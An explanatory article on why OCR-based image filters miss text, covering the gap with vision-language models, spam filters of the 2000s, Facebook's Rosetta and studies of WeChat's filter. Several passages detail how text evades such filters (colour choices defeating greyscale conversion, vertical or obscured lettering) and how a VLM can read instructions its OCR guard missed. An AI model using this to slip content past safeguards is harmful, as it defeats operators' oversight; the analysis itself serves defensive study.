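# OCR-based text filters for images and the text that vision-language models read but the filters miss

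## How an OCR-based filter reads an image, and how it can miss text

Optical character recognition (OCR) software converts the text in an image into a character string. Online services use it for moderation because much of what people post as images is text, such as screenshots, posters and captions on photographs. Tools for typed text, such as lists of forbidden words and trained text classifiers, cannot work on pixels, so an OCR-based filter extracts the text from an image and applies them to the transcript. Mail providers adopted this method in the 2000s to catch spam that put its advertisement in an image.

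A newer use puts such a filter in front of a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The filter has to catch forbidden requests that a user has written into a picture. But the VLM reads the words from the picture itself, not from the filter's transcript, so it may act on text that differs from what the filter checked.

Suppose a gardening forum forbids advertisements and offers its members a VLM assistant that answers questions about their photos. A member uploads a photo of a hand-painted board with PLANT SALE in an arch of ornamental capitals across the top, SATURDAY written vertically down one side, and "cash only" in thin chalk at the foot. The forum's software sends the photo to the assistant and, in parallel, to an OCR engine. The engine returns a transcript, and a text classifier checks it against the rule and decides whether to pass or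 block the photo. The classifier can easily detect the advertisement if the transcript reads "PLANT SALE SATURDAY cash only", but it may well pass the photo if the transcript reads "PIANT SAE", even though every member of the forum would recognise the board as an advertisement.

The filter's reading stage produces the transcript, and its classification stage checks whether the transcript breaks a rule. Research systems for hateful memes (captioned pictures that circulate online) often have the same two stages. Anaissi et al. (2025), in *Detecting and Understanding Hateful Contents in Memes Through Captioning and Visual Question-Answering*, extract the caption with PaddleOCR, an open-source engine, before hate detection begins. They add a machine-written description of the picture because the words alone often do not convey the insult. *Detecting Offensive Memes with Social Biases in Singapore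 Context* (2025) gives the judging model the meme and adds the transcript only if the OCR software has detected text.

When the OCR stage finds no text, the classification stage cannot tell whether the image contains no text or contains text that the OCR missed. The pipeline that built the dataset for *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) discards memes whose PaddleOCR transcript is empty, and according to the paper, some of them are lost because the tool failed. A researcher collecting half a million memes can tolerate that loss, but a filter that treats an empty transcript as clean lets the image through without reporting an error.

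### The steps of a conventional OCR engine

Tesseract illustrates the conventional steps well because its developer, Ray Smith, described both the design and the mistakes. Hewlett-Packard developed the engine from the mid-1980s and released it as open source in 2005. In *History of the Tesseract OCR Engine*, Smith (2013) sorts OCR systems by how they handle early decisions. In naive systems, each step makes a hard decision and passes the result to the next. Mature engines later revise some of those decisions, but neither kind can recover a letter that an early step has erased.

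Preparation usually begins with greyscale conversion, which replaces each pixel's colour with a single brightness value. This does no harm on a printed page, but it can remove most of the contrast on a painted board, where two colours that look clearly different may have nearly the same brightness. Binarisation then compares each pixel with a threshold and makes it either black or white. Faint print suffers most, because strokes that fall on the wrong side of the threshold vanish or break into pieces. The chalked "cash only" would probably be the first text on the board to disappear. Smith (2013) recounts how one statistical method for choosing the threshold worked well on artificial test images but failed on real thin text, in which the half-grey pixels along the edges of the strokes far outnumber the pixels of solid ink. For poor originals, ABBYY, which makes commercial OCR software, recommends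 greyscale scans over black-and-white ones in its *Source image recommendations*.

Next the engine has to find the text. *An Overview of the Tesseract OCR Engine* (Smith, 2007) describes how Tesseract searches for connected components, which are groups of touching pixels, and stores their outlines. It can recognise white letters on black as easily as black on white by looking at how the outlines nest inside one another. On a scanned page, nearly every component is a letter or part of one. A photograph also contains leaves, bricks and shadows, and the engine can skip letters or find them where there are none. *RoMemes* (2024) reports running Tesseract on a collection of Romanian memes after converting them to greyscale and straightening them. A manual check of samples found that the two main kinds of error were lines of random characters between the real lines and words misspelt because Tesseract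 had misread some letters.

OCR can also miss small text. Its accuracy depends on the height of the letters in pixels, and the common advice to scan at 300 dots per inch only makes sense for a scanner. iDigBio's *Technical Issues*, guidance from a project that digitises natural-history collections, reports that Tesseract works best when a lower-case x is at least 20 pixels high. It also notes that 16-point type at 200 dots per inch gives better results than 8-point type at 300, which is consistent with their heights of about 44 and 33 pixels.

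Line finding assumes that text lies in roughly parallel lines. Tesseract sets aside components that are unusually tall or small for their region, fits lines to the rest, and then assigns the components it set aside to the lines where they seem to belong. This method can handle a tilted page. It can also handle a gentle bend, such as the one near a book's spine, because Tesseract fits a smooth curve to the bottoms of the letters, but Smith (2007) warns that the curve can break where it needs several segments. Letters arched over a painted flowerpot are much harder to read than text on a bent page. Tesseract can rotate a block of vertical text and read it normally if layout analysis has recognised the block as vertical. Otherwise, it treats the word SATURDAY written vertically as eight one-letter lines.

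Within a line, the engine separates words by their gaps, then cuts them into characters. Letters that touch, as r and m often do in print, form a single component, which Tesseract tries to split. It stops once the word looks satisfactory, because continuing can split an intact m into "iii" or merge correctly separated letters into an m. According to Smith, this means Tesseract sometimes stops at an acceptable but wrong reading before it reaches the right one.

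Recognition then compares each candidate character with stored examples. Tesseract's original classifier was trained on only 20 samples each of 94 characters in eight fonts and four styles, 60,160 samples in all. It matched small fragments of outline so that damaged letters would still score well, but the outlines of decorative letters may not resemble any stored example. Smith (2013) lists italic and script-like fonts among the things that make even English hard to recognize. Tesseract also has an adaptive classifier, which learns the document's own font from words it has already read with confidence. On a large enough document, this cuts errors by 30–60%. A board with five words on it provides very little to learn from, and most images that a moderation filter handles are closer to that amount of text than to a book's.

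The last step is language correction. For each way of dividing up a word, Tesseract compares the best dictionary word, the best number and the best string based on the shapes alone. This corrects many ordinary words, but it can wrongly replace names, slang and unusual spellings with the nearest dictionary word. Smith found that on clear English text, the engine reached its highest accuracy only when the language model's influence was tightly limited.

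Recent engines merge several of these steps. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (Song and Shmatikov, 2018) describes the neural version of Tesseract, which still performs layout analysis and cuts the page into lines. It then feeds each line to a network as one greyscale strip. The network scores every possible character at successive positions along the strip, and a decoder collapses repeats and blanks, so that c, a, a, blank, t, t becomes "cat". This avoids the errors that come from cutting words into letters in a separate step, but the network still depends on layout analysis to find each line.

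### How a vision-language model reads

A VLM's software first shrinks the picture or cuts it into tiles to fit a size the model accepts, then divides the result into small square patches. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels yields 4,096 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A neural network called a vision encoder turns the patches into lists of numbers that reflect each patch and its surroundings. A connector converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then composes its answer from the picture and the user's question together, and writes out a transcript only if the user asks for one. Shrinking can make small print unreadable for a VLM, as it can for an OCR engine. When a photo 4,000 pixels wide is shrunk to 1,000, letters 20 pixels high become 5 pixels high.

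Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, looked for the point at which written words enter the language model. They took photographs that contained signs, labels or screens, made copies with the writing painted out, and recorded how the model's internal activity differed between the two. A single direction accounted for up to 72.9% of the variance in these differences. When they removed the strongest such directions from Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, its accuracy at reading text fell by as much as 69.6 percentage points, while interventions in the same region slightly improved its counting of objects. The sensitive layers were near the middle of that model, which feeds visual information into several layers, and much earlier in two model families that feed it all in at the start. The exact layer varied with the type of image.

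It is possible to locate where a vision-language model reads text in an image, but the text is represented there as a pattern of activity, not as a string that a keyword search could scan. OpenAI put OCR screening in front of GPT-4V in 2023, and its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) acknowledges that, in practice, text-based searches for known misuse no longer work directly on instructions once someone moves them into a screenshot.

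A VLM also draws on what it has learned about which words are likely. If a board is surrounded by plant pots and the letters P, A, N, T, S, A and E are in the right places, the model can easily fill in "PLANT SALE". A conventional OCR engine works mostly from the shape of each letter, with at most a dictionary to help. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak et al., 2026) measured this effect by having 15 systems transcribe 1,455 rendered pages in English, Chinese and Korean, with about 5% of the characters altered. VLMs often transcribed the misspelling "prbolem" as "problem". On English pages, where letters inside words had been scrambled, 27% of Qwen3.5-4B's errors restored the original word, as did 59% of the errors made by olmOCR-2, a VLM specialised in transcription. The share was zero for Tesseract and docTR, two conventional engines.

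Those are shares of errors, and the errors were uncommon. In a separate test on single highlighted words, Qwen3-VL-4B copied 69% of scrambled words exactly and restored 4.9% to their correct spelling. Nearly all the restorations occurred when the model's internal representation of the scrambled word barely differed from that of the intact word. Another VLM, Gemini-3-Flash, restored none. A model that copies "prbolem" exactly may still understand what it means, and that understanding is what matters if the model acts on the text.

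Lee and colleagues used sharp pages, so their test shows that expectation can override clear evidence, but not how well it fills in for missing evidence. Vatsi, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring that in *Beyond OCR Accuracy*. They heavily blurred 4,013 images and asked 7,000 questions about the text in them. Qwen2-VL, a small VLM working directly from the image, gave exactly the right answer 38% of the time. Two pipelines that ran OCR first and passed the transcript to the same VLM scored 32.5% and 28%. After the researchers trained the pipelines' OCR components on blurred text, those scores rose to 42.8% and 57.5%.

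This is evidence against a general rule that VLMs read better than OCR engines. Context helped the VLM beat engines that hadn't been trained for blur, but engines that had been trained for it beat the VLM. The VLM had no such training and is small by 2026 standards, so we can't infer much from the comparison about how the largest models would do on the same pictures. It is safer to say that VLMs and OCR engines make different mistakes. For example, OpenAI's testers saw GPT-4V merge neighbouring labels in a diagram and overlook characters.

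### Reading failures and classification failures

Either stage can let a forbidden image through. Suppose 100 images break a rule, the engine reads the text of 90 correctly, and the classifier flags 80% of those. The filter catches 72 images and misses 28, 10 at the reading stage and 18 at the classification stage.

A perfect OCR engine would raise the number caught from 72 to 80, while a perfect classifier behind the existing engine would raise it to 90. The total of 28 misses doesn't show this difference. With other error rates, better OCR could help more, and the only way to find out is to compare the transcripts with the text in the images. The split between OCR and classifier errors is also only approximate, because a classifier sometimes flags a garbled transcript based on the words that survived.

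The standard measure of a transcript's quality is the character error rate (CER). It counts the changes needed to turn the transcript into the true text and divides by the length of the true text:

CER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of substituted characters, D the number the engine dropped, I the number it inserted, and N the number of characters in the true text. "PIANT SAE" for "PLANT SALE" contains one substitution and one omission in ten characters, counting the space, so its CER is 20%. The rate has no upper limit, because an engine can insert any amount of extra text. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026) tested engines on the script of Hindi. Blurring the images raised the CER of DeepSeek-OCR, a newer engine that is itself a VLM, from 3.58% to 111.8%.

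A keyword list can miss words even when the CER is low, because an exact match needs every letter to be correct. If errors affect each character independently with probability p, OCR reads an n-letter word correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a ten-letter word and a 2% error rate, this probability is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. At a 10% error rate, it is 0.90¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the list misses the word nearly two times in three.

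OCR errors are not independent of each other. Smith (2007) reports that Tesseract misread 2.02% of the characters in one set of scanned pages and 4.28% of the words, excluding the most common ones. Independent errors at that character rate would affect about 11% of six-letter words. The errors probably cluster where the print is smudged or broken, so most words on a long page are still read correctly. But if an image contains only one short message, in a style that OCR reads poorly, the filter may misread the whole message.

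OCR accuracy also depends on the language. Smith (2013) reports a character substitution rate of 0.47% for English and 6.43% for Hindi. If these rates are used directly in the formula, a ten-character keyword would be read correctly about 95% of the time in English and about half the time in Hindi. OCR engines have improved in the more than ten years since, but a filter that works well in English can still be much weaker in other languages with the same rules.

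An operator can loosen the match by accepting words with one wrong letter. With an OCR engine that misreads 10% of letters, the filter then catches the ten-letter word about 74% of the time instead of 35%. Looser matching also causes more false alarms, especially on short words. A gardening forum that blocks "sale" and tolerates one wrong letter will also block "sage". Trained classifiers avoid some of this by weighing the whole transcript, but their decisions can also depend on a few words. Song and Shmatikov give this sensitivity as the reason small OCR errors lead to larger errors in later processing.

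For the same reason, CER is a poor guide to whether a filter works. In the blur experiment by Vatsi and colleagues, the pipeline with the lower CER (0.42 against 0.46) answered fewer questions correctly (42.8% against 57.5%). Losing a product name or a number reduced accuracy far more than scattered errors in text irrelevant to the questions. Similarly, a filter that transcribes "SATURDAY cash only" perfectly but drops "SALE" can miss an advertisement despite a fairly low error rate.

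### Four cases

The filter and the vision-language model can each read or miss the text in an image, so there are four possible outcomes. The table continues the invented example of 100 violating images, of which the filter's engine reads 90.

| | Filter reads the text | Filter misses the text |
|---|---|---|
| **Protected model reads the text** | 85 | 9 |
| **Protected model misses the text** | 5 | 1 |

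In the 85 images that both the model and the filter read, any miss is a classification failure. The 9 that only the model reads make up the reading gap, which is the share of images whose text the protected model reads correctly and the filter does not, here 9%. Subtracting the filter's accuracy from the model's gives only 4 points (94 images against 90), because the 5 images that only the filter reads offset part of the gap. Two readers with the same accuracy can have a large gap between them if they misread different images, so estimating the gap requires running both on the same test data. The gap measures exposure rather than harm, since a model that has read a forbidden request may still refuse it.

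Text that only the filter reads is the least worrying case for the model's operator, but it isn't a fluke. The blur that made DeepSeek-OCR much worse at reading Devanagari hardly affected the older engine EasyOCR. A filter using EasyOCR would therefore have read that text better than a model as fragile as DeepSeek-OCR.

A shared blind spot is text that people can read but both the filter and the protected model miss. It is nearly harmless if the filter exists only to protect the model from written instructions, because a model can hardly follow an instruction it has not read. But if people will look at the image, the filter has failed completely. The board on the gardening forum, for example, advertises to members even if no software can read it.

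Filters and VLMs sometimes miss the same text because it was deliberately hidden. *Hate in Plain Sight* (2025) tested moderation classifiers and VLMs on 1,571 AI-generated images that contain hateful messages as optical illusions. Filters and VLMs can also both miss ordinary text. In *GlotOCR Bench*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2026) rendered real text in more than 100 scripts and found that most VLMs read fewer than ten of them well, and even the strongest read no more than thirty. On unfamiliar scripts, the models produced noise or substituted characters from a similar script they knew. The models generally did better on scripts that were more common in their training data, so a filter and a VLM trained on similar collections of text will tend to fail on the same scripts. Comparing their outputs will not reveal the missed text, because it appears in neither, so someone who reads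 the script has to check the image.

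## Image spam and the first OCR filters, 2004–2008

Early spam filters searched an email's typed text for forbidden words, and spammers responded by misspelling them. Later filters used statistical classifiers, which learn the words typical of spam from sorted examples. By late 2004, some spammers were putting the whole advertisement in an attached picture, which most mail programs displayed automatically. They filled the typed part with random or harmless words to mislead the classifier. This became known as image spam, and much of it promoted shares or medicines.

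Image spam grew quickly. Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006), in *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, counted images in the spam that reached their own mailboxes at the University of Cagliari. Images appeared in 4% of that spam between October 2004 and August 2005, and in 25% between April and August 2006. In SpamArchive, a public collection of spam donated by users, the share rose from 9% in 2005 to 17% in the first half of 2006.

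Some commercial filters kept signatures of known spam images, but these matched little beyond exact copies. Spammers often designed one template and altered it at random for each recipient. *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection* (2007) therefore proposed searching for images that looked similar to spam already caught by other methods. This does not require reading the text in the images, but it works only after another method has caught part of the batch.

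### OCR followed by text classification

Fumera and colleagues treated the words in an image as another form of the email's message. They extracted the words with ABBYY's FineReader 7.0 and passed them to a text classifier, a support vector machine that added up a weight for each word. They trained it only on typed text to keep garbled OCR output out of its vocabulary. Because OCR was slow, they suggested running it only on emails that faster tests could not classify, and storing each transcript to avoid processing the same image twice.

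They tested the design on their own collection of about 21,000 spam emails and on 142,897 from SpamArchive. The legitimate mail came from the public emails of employees at Enron, an American energy company. Because spam changes over time, they trained the classifier on older emails and tested it on newer ones. The table gives the share of image spam that the classifier missed with a 20,000-word vocabulary. They set the classifier's threshold to flag at most 5% or 1% of legitimate mail.

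| Text given to the classifier | Own spam, 5% limit | Own spam, 1% limit | SpamArchive, 5% limit | SpamArchive, 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text only | 7.7% | 36.9% | 4.7% | 30.0% |
| Typed text and OCR transcript | 3.8% | 25.3% | 2.9% | 25.0% |
| OCR transcript only | 4.8% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 22.9% |

The typed text alone was enough to catch most image spam, because many spammers still left recognisable sales talk in it. Adding the transcript reduced the misses in every column. At the stricter limit, ignoring the typed text, which was often meant to mislead, worked even better. When the transcript was added to the typed text in the researchers' own collection, the classifier newly caught 10–20% of image spam but missed 3–4% that it had previously caught, averaged over several vocabulary sizes.

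The researchers also transcribed their own images by hand, which shows how much OCR errors affected the results. At the 1% limit, the classifier missed 19.2% with the hand-made transcripts and 19.0% with the OCR ones. Perfect OCR would therefore not have reduced the misses, which were classification failures. In some cases the classifier did slightly worse with the correct text, because that text included financial words that were also common in Enron's legitimate mail.

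None of the legitimate emails contained an image, so the 5% and 1% limits don't measure how often the filter would block an innocent screenshot or scan. The spam images were also easy to read because spammers were not yet obscuring the text in them. Fumera and colleagues expected this to change but did not consider it an immediate concern. In August 2006, four months before their paper appeared, *Fighting image spam* (Edge, 2006) already described images with misspelt words and noise behind the letters.

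### FuzzyOCR and approximate matching

Edge was writing about SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter. It applies many rules to an email, adds up their scores and by default labels the email spam if the total exceeds 5. SpamAssassin's first OCR plug-in looked for exact keywords in the transcript. Christian Holler extended it into FuzzyOCR, which also accepts words that nearly match.

FuzzyOCR measures nearness by edit distance, the smallest number of character changes that turn one string into another, which is also the count behind the character error rate. Navarro, in *A Guided Tour to Approximate String Matching*, gives "survey" and "surgery" as an example: their distance is 2, because one letter has to change and another has to be added. FuzzyOCR divides the distance by the length of the word on its list:

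relative distance = edit distance / length of the listed word

Holler's documentation on Apache's wiki uses the word "investor". Suppose the OCR engine misreads the V and returns "IN\lESTORS". The plug-in ignores capitals and removes special characters, digits and spaces, which leaves "inlestors". It also accepts matches inside longer strings, so it can compare "investor" with the first eight letters, "inlestor". They differ by one substitution, a relative distance of 1/8, or 0.125. The original default tolerance of 0.3 allows two changes in an eight-letter word, so the plug-in finds the word.

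The same arithmetic applies to correctly read words that have nothing to do with spam:

| Text in the image | Changes needed to match "investor" | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| inlestors (misread "investors") | 1 | 0.125 |
| inventor | 1 | 0.125 |
| ancestor | 2 | 0.25 |
| investigate | 2 | 0.25 |
| restore | 3 | 0.375 |

Any tolerance loose enough to accept the misread word also accepts "inventor". At 0.3 the plug-in also accepts "ancestor" and "investigate", and at 0.4 it would accept "restore". The number of possible matches grows very fast with the tolerance. Counting substitutions alone, 200 strings differ from an eight-letter word in exactly one letter, 17,500 in two and 875,000 in three. Few of these are real words, but OCR output also contains many strings that aren't words. Removing spaces creates more matches, so "a thin vest or a jacket" contains "investor" with no letters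 changed.

FuzzyOCR's later settings, as distributed by Debian, reduced this risk. The default tolerance fell to 0.25, and users could set a different one for each word. Matches that did not depend on removing spaces counted for more. An image needed two matches to score, but it then received 5 points, enough on its own to bring the email to SpamAssassin's threshold. The settings also included a warning that scanning PDF files might classify important documents as spam. Context-aware word lists were still only planned, according to the feature list reproduced in *fuzzyocr for Debian* (Mennucc1, 2008).

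In a comment under Edge's article, Holler wrote that most legitimate images did not come close to being flagged by FuzzyOCR, except for screenshots, which were likely to cause a false alarm if they contained words from the list. He gave no rates. Other readers of the article wanted to drop fuzzy matching and feed the transcripts to SpamAssassin's statistical classifier. They argued that an OCR engine repeats its mistakes, so a garbled word such as "INVESToR" would become a strong sign of spam. Holler replied that the mistakes varied with colour, font and size, and that the classifier would learn more junk than useful words. A later plug-in, BayesOCR, did pass transcripts to the classifier.

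### SpamAssassin against obscured text

In November 2007, the industry magazine Virus Bulletin published *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, a systematic test by Biggio, Fumera and colleagues in the Cagliari group. They took 1,779 spam emails with attached images that they had received between July 2006 and February 2007, and replaced each image with one of their own. The new images contained several words from the OCR plug-in's list in a font that the engine read easily. They then obscured the text in three ways common in real spam, at ten strengths, and judged that people could still read it at the highest. They used the older plug-in with exact matching, which adds 3 points if it finds a keyword, to see how obscuring the text affected OCR without any correction afterwards.

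The plug-in recognised every clean image. When the images were obscured at the highest strength, it recognised none of them with two of the three methods and about 66% with the third. The words were on its list and it had found them in the clean images, so it failed at the reading stage.

SpamAssassin as a whole did much better. Its best configuration combined a statistical classifier for the typed text with internet lookups, such as blacklists and networks that share reports of known spam. It still caught between 75% and 90% of the emails that evaded the plug-in, and the lookups contributed more than the classifier. Both methods rely on the email around the picture, so neither is available to a moderation filter that receives only an uploaded picture.

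The group then tested the original images and added 253 emails that had more than one image. Without OCR, the best configuration caught over 80% of this spam. The plug-in recognised only about 25%, most of which the other rules already caught, so it raised the total by 6 percentage points. About 15% still got through. In this test, either stage could have caused the plug-in's misses.

These results do not cover FuzzyOCR, which would probably have recovered some of the lightly damaged words, or false alarms, because every test email was spam. They still show how much had changed since the group's first study, in which even a perfect transcript would not have helped. Biggio and colleagues concluded that OCR modules were useful mainly against phishing, where the email must be clean to look like it came from a bank or shop.

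### Obscured text as evidence of spam

The group had already begun to work on another method, in which the filter would look for the clutter obscuring the message instead of trying to read through it. Clutter can suggest spam because someone who sends an ordinary picture has little reason to make its text hard for software to read. *The emerging role of visual pattern recognition in spam filtering*, by Roli, Fumera and Pillai, compared the method to noticing an intruder because his camouflage looks suspicious.

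The filter needs measurable signs for this. *Image Spam Filtering Using Visual Information* (2007), by the same group, proposed two, both aimed at the damage that makes OCR fail. One detects characters that have broken into pieces or merged with their neighbours. The other detects noise around the characters in the binarised, black-and-white image. A measure that the group used for this purpose is perimetric complexity:

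perimetric complexity = (length of the boundary between black and white)² / black area

A clean stroke 12 pixels long and 2 wide has a boundary of 28 pixels and an area of 24, so its complexity is 28²/24, or about 33. Adding ten separate one-pixel specks, which together add 40 to the boundary but only 10 to the area, raises the complexity to 68²/34, or 136. A small amount of dirt thus changes the value a great deal, and the filter doesn't have to recognise any letters to measure it.

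The group's own evaluations in 2007 were preliminary. Fumera, Roli and colleagues (2008) then reported that features derived from these measures improved a classifier that had used only general properties of the image. Gargiulo and Sansone, two researchers in Naples, published more detailed results in *Visual and OCR-Based Features for Detecting Image Spam* (2008). They combined perimetric complexity and measures of texture with signs of trouble in the OCR output, such as a high proportion of special characters. They used the transcript as evidence that an image had been doctored and did not try to interpret what it said.

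On 3,395 emails from a university's mail server for students, the filter was 94.31% accurate with visual features alone, 94.79% with OCR features alone and 96.98% with both. Only 151 of the emails were legitimate, so marking every email as spam would have been 95.6% accurate, better than using either set of features alone. The accuracy figures also do not show how many of the 151 legitimate emails the combined filter blocked. Its 97% accuracy on a public collection of 2,008 legitimate and 3,298 spam images is stronger evidence that it worked, since marking every image as spam would have been only 62% accurate there.

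Even that figure may be higher than a filter would achieve in use. Gargiulo and Sansone used cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of a collection and tests on the rest. Unless the split keeps batches together, altered copies of one template can end up in both the training and test sets, so the filter is partly tested on images very similar to those it was trained on. Fumera and colleagues had split their emails by date because they expected a random split to give overly optimistic results.

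The method's main drawback is that it can block poor scans of legitimate documents. A weak photocopy breaks letters into pieces, a heavy one merges them, and dust on the scanner glass leaves specks around them. The filter measures this damage but not whether it was deliberate. Gargiulo and Sansone left low-quality scans of legitimate documents to future work, so their results do not show how many a filter would block. One reader of Edge's article said he sometimes received scanned newspaper cuttings by email, so a rule against damaged text could be worse for him than the spam.

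The method also cannot catch a clean image, such as a well-made phishing email. The Cagliari group therefore wanted to combine it with OCR, and *Image spam filtering using textual and visual information* (Fumera, Roli and Biggio, 2007) discusses both approaches together. OCR can read text that a spammer leaves clean, while the other method can detect signs that he has obscured it. The combination still misses images whose text is damaged enough to spoil the transcript but not enough to stand out from an ordinary bad scan.

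### CAPTCHAs and the end of the wave

Websites were already using text that people could read but software could not. It appeared in CAPTCHAs, automated tests that at the time usually asked visitors to prove they were human by typing out distorted letters. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University coined the term in 2000 and developed an early version for Yahoo. CAPTCHAs kept out programs that spammers used to register accounts, but by January 2007 the Cagliari group was receiving spam whose images seemed to use similar methods. Roli and colleagues found it ironic that spammers had adopted a defence against spam.

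In both image spam and CAPTCHAs, distortion that defeats software also tires the reader. Holler thought this limited spammers more, because a visitor who wants an account will put up with an ugly CAPTCHA, while an advertisement has to appeal to someone who never asked for it. Defenders faced a further problem, since any OCR engine good enough to read obscured spam could also help spammers break CAPTCHAs. Spammers had an easier method too. Virus Bulletin's *Spam Bulletin* (2007) reported that they were offering people a strip show in return for solving CAPTCHAs.

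It is unclear what ended the wave of image spam. Better filters may have made it unprofitable, and the SpamAssassin test suggests that obscured text gave spammers only a modest advantage against a filter with many other rules. Spammers were also trying other formats. One firm counted 15 million spam emails with MP3 sound files in October 2007, according to the same issue of Virus Bulletin. FuzzyOCR has had no maintainer since June 2009, which is consistent with a decline in image spam, although volunteers abandon software for many reasons.

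## OCR filters on large platforms, 2018–2019

By 2018, large platforms were running OCR on far more images than the spam filters of the 2000s had handled. Facebook was extracting text from more than a billion images and video frames a day. In China, Tencent was checking pictures posted on WeChat, its chat app, which had about a billion monthly users. At this scale, OCR's speed matters nearly as much as its accuracy, and both companies made choices that saved time but caused their systems to miss some text.

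### Facebook's Rosetta

Facebook introduced its OCR system, Rosetta, in a 2018 post on its engineering blog. Rosetta processed an average of about 11,600 public images and video frames per second from Facebook and Instagram. Classifiers then used the extracted text to find posts that broke the rules, including hate speech in several languages. The text also helped with photo search and screen readers. The paper *Rosetta* (Borisyuk, Gordo and Sivakumar, 2018) explains the design in more detail, mainly for search and recommendation.

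Uploaded images waited in a queue until servers had capacity to process them. A simple classifier estimated whether each image contained text, and only images that scored above a threshold went further. The software then shrank the image to 800 pixels on its longer side. A detection network, adapted from one that finds objects in photographs, drew rectangles around likely words, and a recognition network read each rectangle separately, character by character. Text could therefore be lost before it reached a moderation classifier if the first classifier scored the image below the threshold, the detector missed a word, or the recogniser misread it.

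The recogniser used no dictionary. Borisyuk and colleagues knew a fixed word list would improve accuracy on the words it contained, but they also needed to read web addresses, email addresses and special symbols. Omitting the dictionary suits moderation, because dictionary correction can erase slang and deliberate misspellings.

Detection took the most computing time, so most of the compromises between speed and accuracy were there. Cutting candidate regions from 1,000 to 100 per image doubled the speed and made detection slightly less accurate. Using images larger than 800 pixels improved detection only a little and took much longer. The improvement may be larger than average for images with small print, which suffers most from shrinking.

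Borisyuk and colleagues give only relative results for Rosetta, so the share of words it missed cannot be determined. For example, they report that adding real photographs and images labelled by people to the artificial training images improved the detector's score by 57%, but they do not give the score itself. Recognition errors reduced the share of words that the whole system recovered, and counting words with one wrong character as correct removed about a third of this loss. They considered such errors acceptable for many uses. An exact-keyword filter would still miss those words, although Facebook's trained classifiers could probably handle some of them.

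Facebook used a single model to read many languages, including Arabic and Hindi. The model read Arabic words from left to right, and the software then reversed the characters. Facebook warned that a model for so many languages might be mediocre in each of them. Human-labelled images were scarce for many languages, so the company generated artificial ones by placing text on public photos. In Arabic, the artificial images helped most where there were few labelled ones.

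Many of the images that concerned Facebook were memes with a caption laid over a picture. The company therefore skipped the step of fitting artificial text to surfaces in a scene, and accepted lower accuracy on signs and shopfronts. The painted board in the gardening example would have been hard for Rosetta to read. Facebook also listed rotated, warped and obscured text as unsolved problems, and noted that image spammers kept changing their methods, as they had in 2006.

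### Measuring WeChat's filter from outside

Most of the evidence about WeChat's filter comes from Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto that studies censorship and surveillance. Its researchers had no access to the software, so they inferred how it worked from which images disappeared.

The filter in these studies was used for political censorship. Chinese law makes companies liable for what their users post, and WeChat hid forbidden images from accounts registered to mainland Chinese phone numbers without telling anyone. Citizen Lab's *(Can't) Picture This 2* (2019) examined 212 images that Tencent had blocked on Qzone, its blogging service. Seventy-five concerned the Chinese government, and 60 concerned particular events, such as a scandal at the Supreme People's Court. Some were neutral news pictures. Each image the filter missed was a failure for Tencent, but the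 miss protected a user's speech.

The first study, Citizen Lab's *(Can't) Picture This* (2018), tested WeChat Moments, a feed in which users share pictures with their contacts. The researchers posted an image from an international account and checked whether a Chinese account could still see it after 60 seconds. Automatic removal usually took between 5 and 30 seconds, so the cut-off helped to exclude decisions by human censors. Knockel, Ruan and Crete-Nishihata point out in *An analysis of automatic image filtering on WeChat Moments* that they could see only whether the filter had removed the image, and got no transcript, score or reason.

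They nevertheless found that WeChat used two filters. When they created new images containing only forbidden words, WeChat removed many of them. It could hardly have recognised these as copies of known pictures, so it must have read the text. WeChat also removed pictures that contained no forbidden text, which an OCR-based filter could not have caught.

The researchers tested whether WeChat's second filter was a classifier that recognised forbidden subjects or a tool that compared each upload with a list of particular pictures. They moved the pixels around in 15 blocked pictures while keeping the subjects recognisable, and all 15 got through. A classifier trained on subjects should have caught at least some of them, so the researchers concluded that WeChat was comparing uploads with a list.

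They also tested which words the OCR-based filter looked for. In April 2018 they made images from 876 keyword combinations that WeChat was already blocking in typed group chats, and 309 of them (35%) triggered the filter. Combinations about particular events triggered it in 14 of 17 cases, and neutral references to Communist Party policy in 18 of 84. The researchers concluded that WeChat used a different list for images. The classification stage therefore probably allowed most of the 567 combinations that got through, so they provide little evidence of how well the filter read text.

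WeChat blocked an image only if it contained every part of a listed combination. One combination had four parts: "credit score", "big data", "social media" and "Social Credit System". This rule reduces false alarms, but misreading a single part can let the image through. If an OCR engine reads each part correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it reads all four correctly only 81% of the time.

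### Working out the OCR steps

To study the reading stage, the researchers used only words they knew would trigger the image filter. They made test images with text that people could read but that a particular OCR step would make unreadable. If the filter missed the text, it probably used that step. If it caught the text, it either did not use the step or carried it out differently.

They ran similar tests on two other engines, Tesseract.js and Tencent's Cloud OCR. Tesseract.js is a version of Tesseract for web browsers, and they could inspect its code to check their reasoning. Tencent's Cloud OCR is a commercial service that returned the text it recognized and might share components with WeChat's filter.

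| Step under test | WeChat's filter | Tencent's Cloud OCR | Tesseract.js |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale conversion | Missed all 150 images | Missed the text in a smaller test | Missed the text |
| One black-and-white threshold for the whole image | Caught the one test image | Read the text | Missed the text |
| Joining fragments into characters | Missed 48 of 50 images | Often read the text | Missed all the images |

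There is strong evidence that WeChat's filter converted images to greyscale. The researchers tested three common formulas for calculating the brightness of a coloured pixel, using text in six colours. With two of the formulas, WeChat missed the text in only two of the six colours, but with the third it missed all six. This is hard to explain unless the filter used the third formula or a very similar one. The researchers then made the 150 images in the table, each containing between 1 and 25 keyword combinations, and all of them passed the filter.

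An OCR engine could fix this failure by also checking an image's red, green and blue channels separately, since text that differs from its background in colour must differ in at least one channel. This would take more computing for every image, including the great majority that contain no hidden text.

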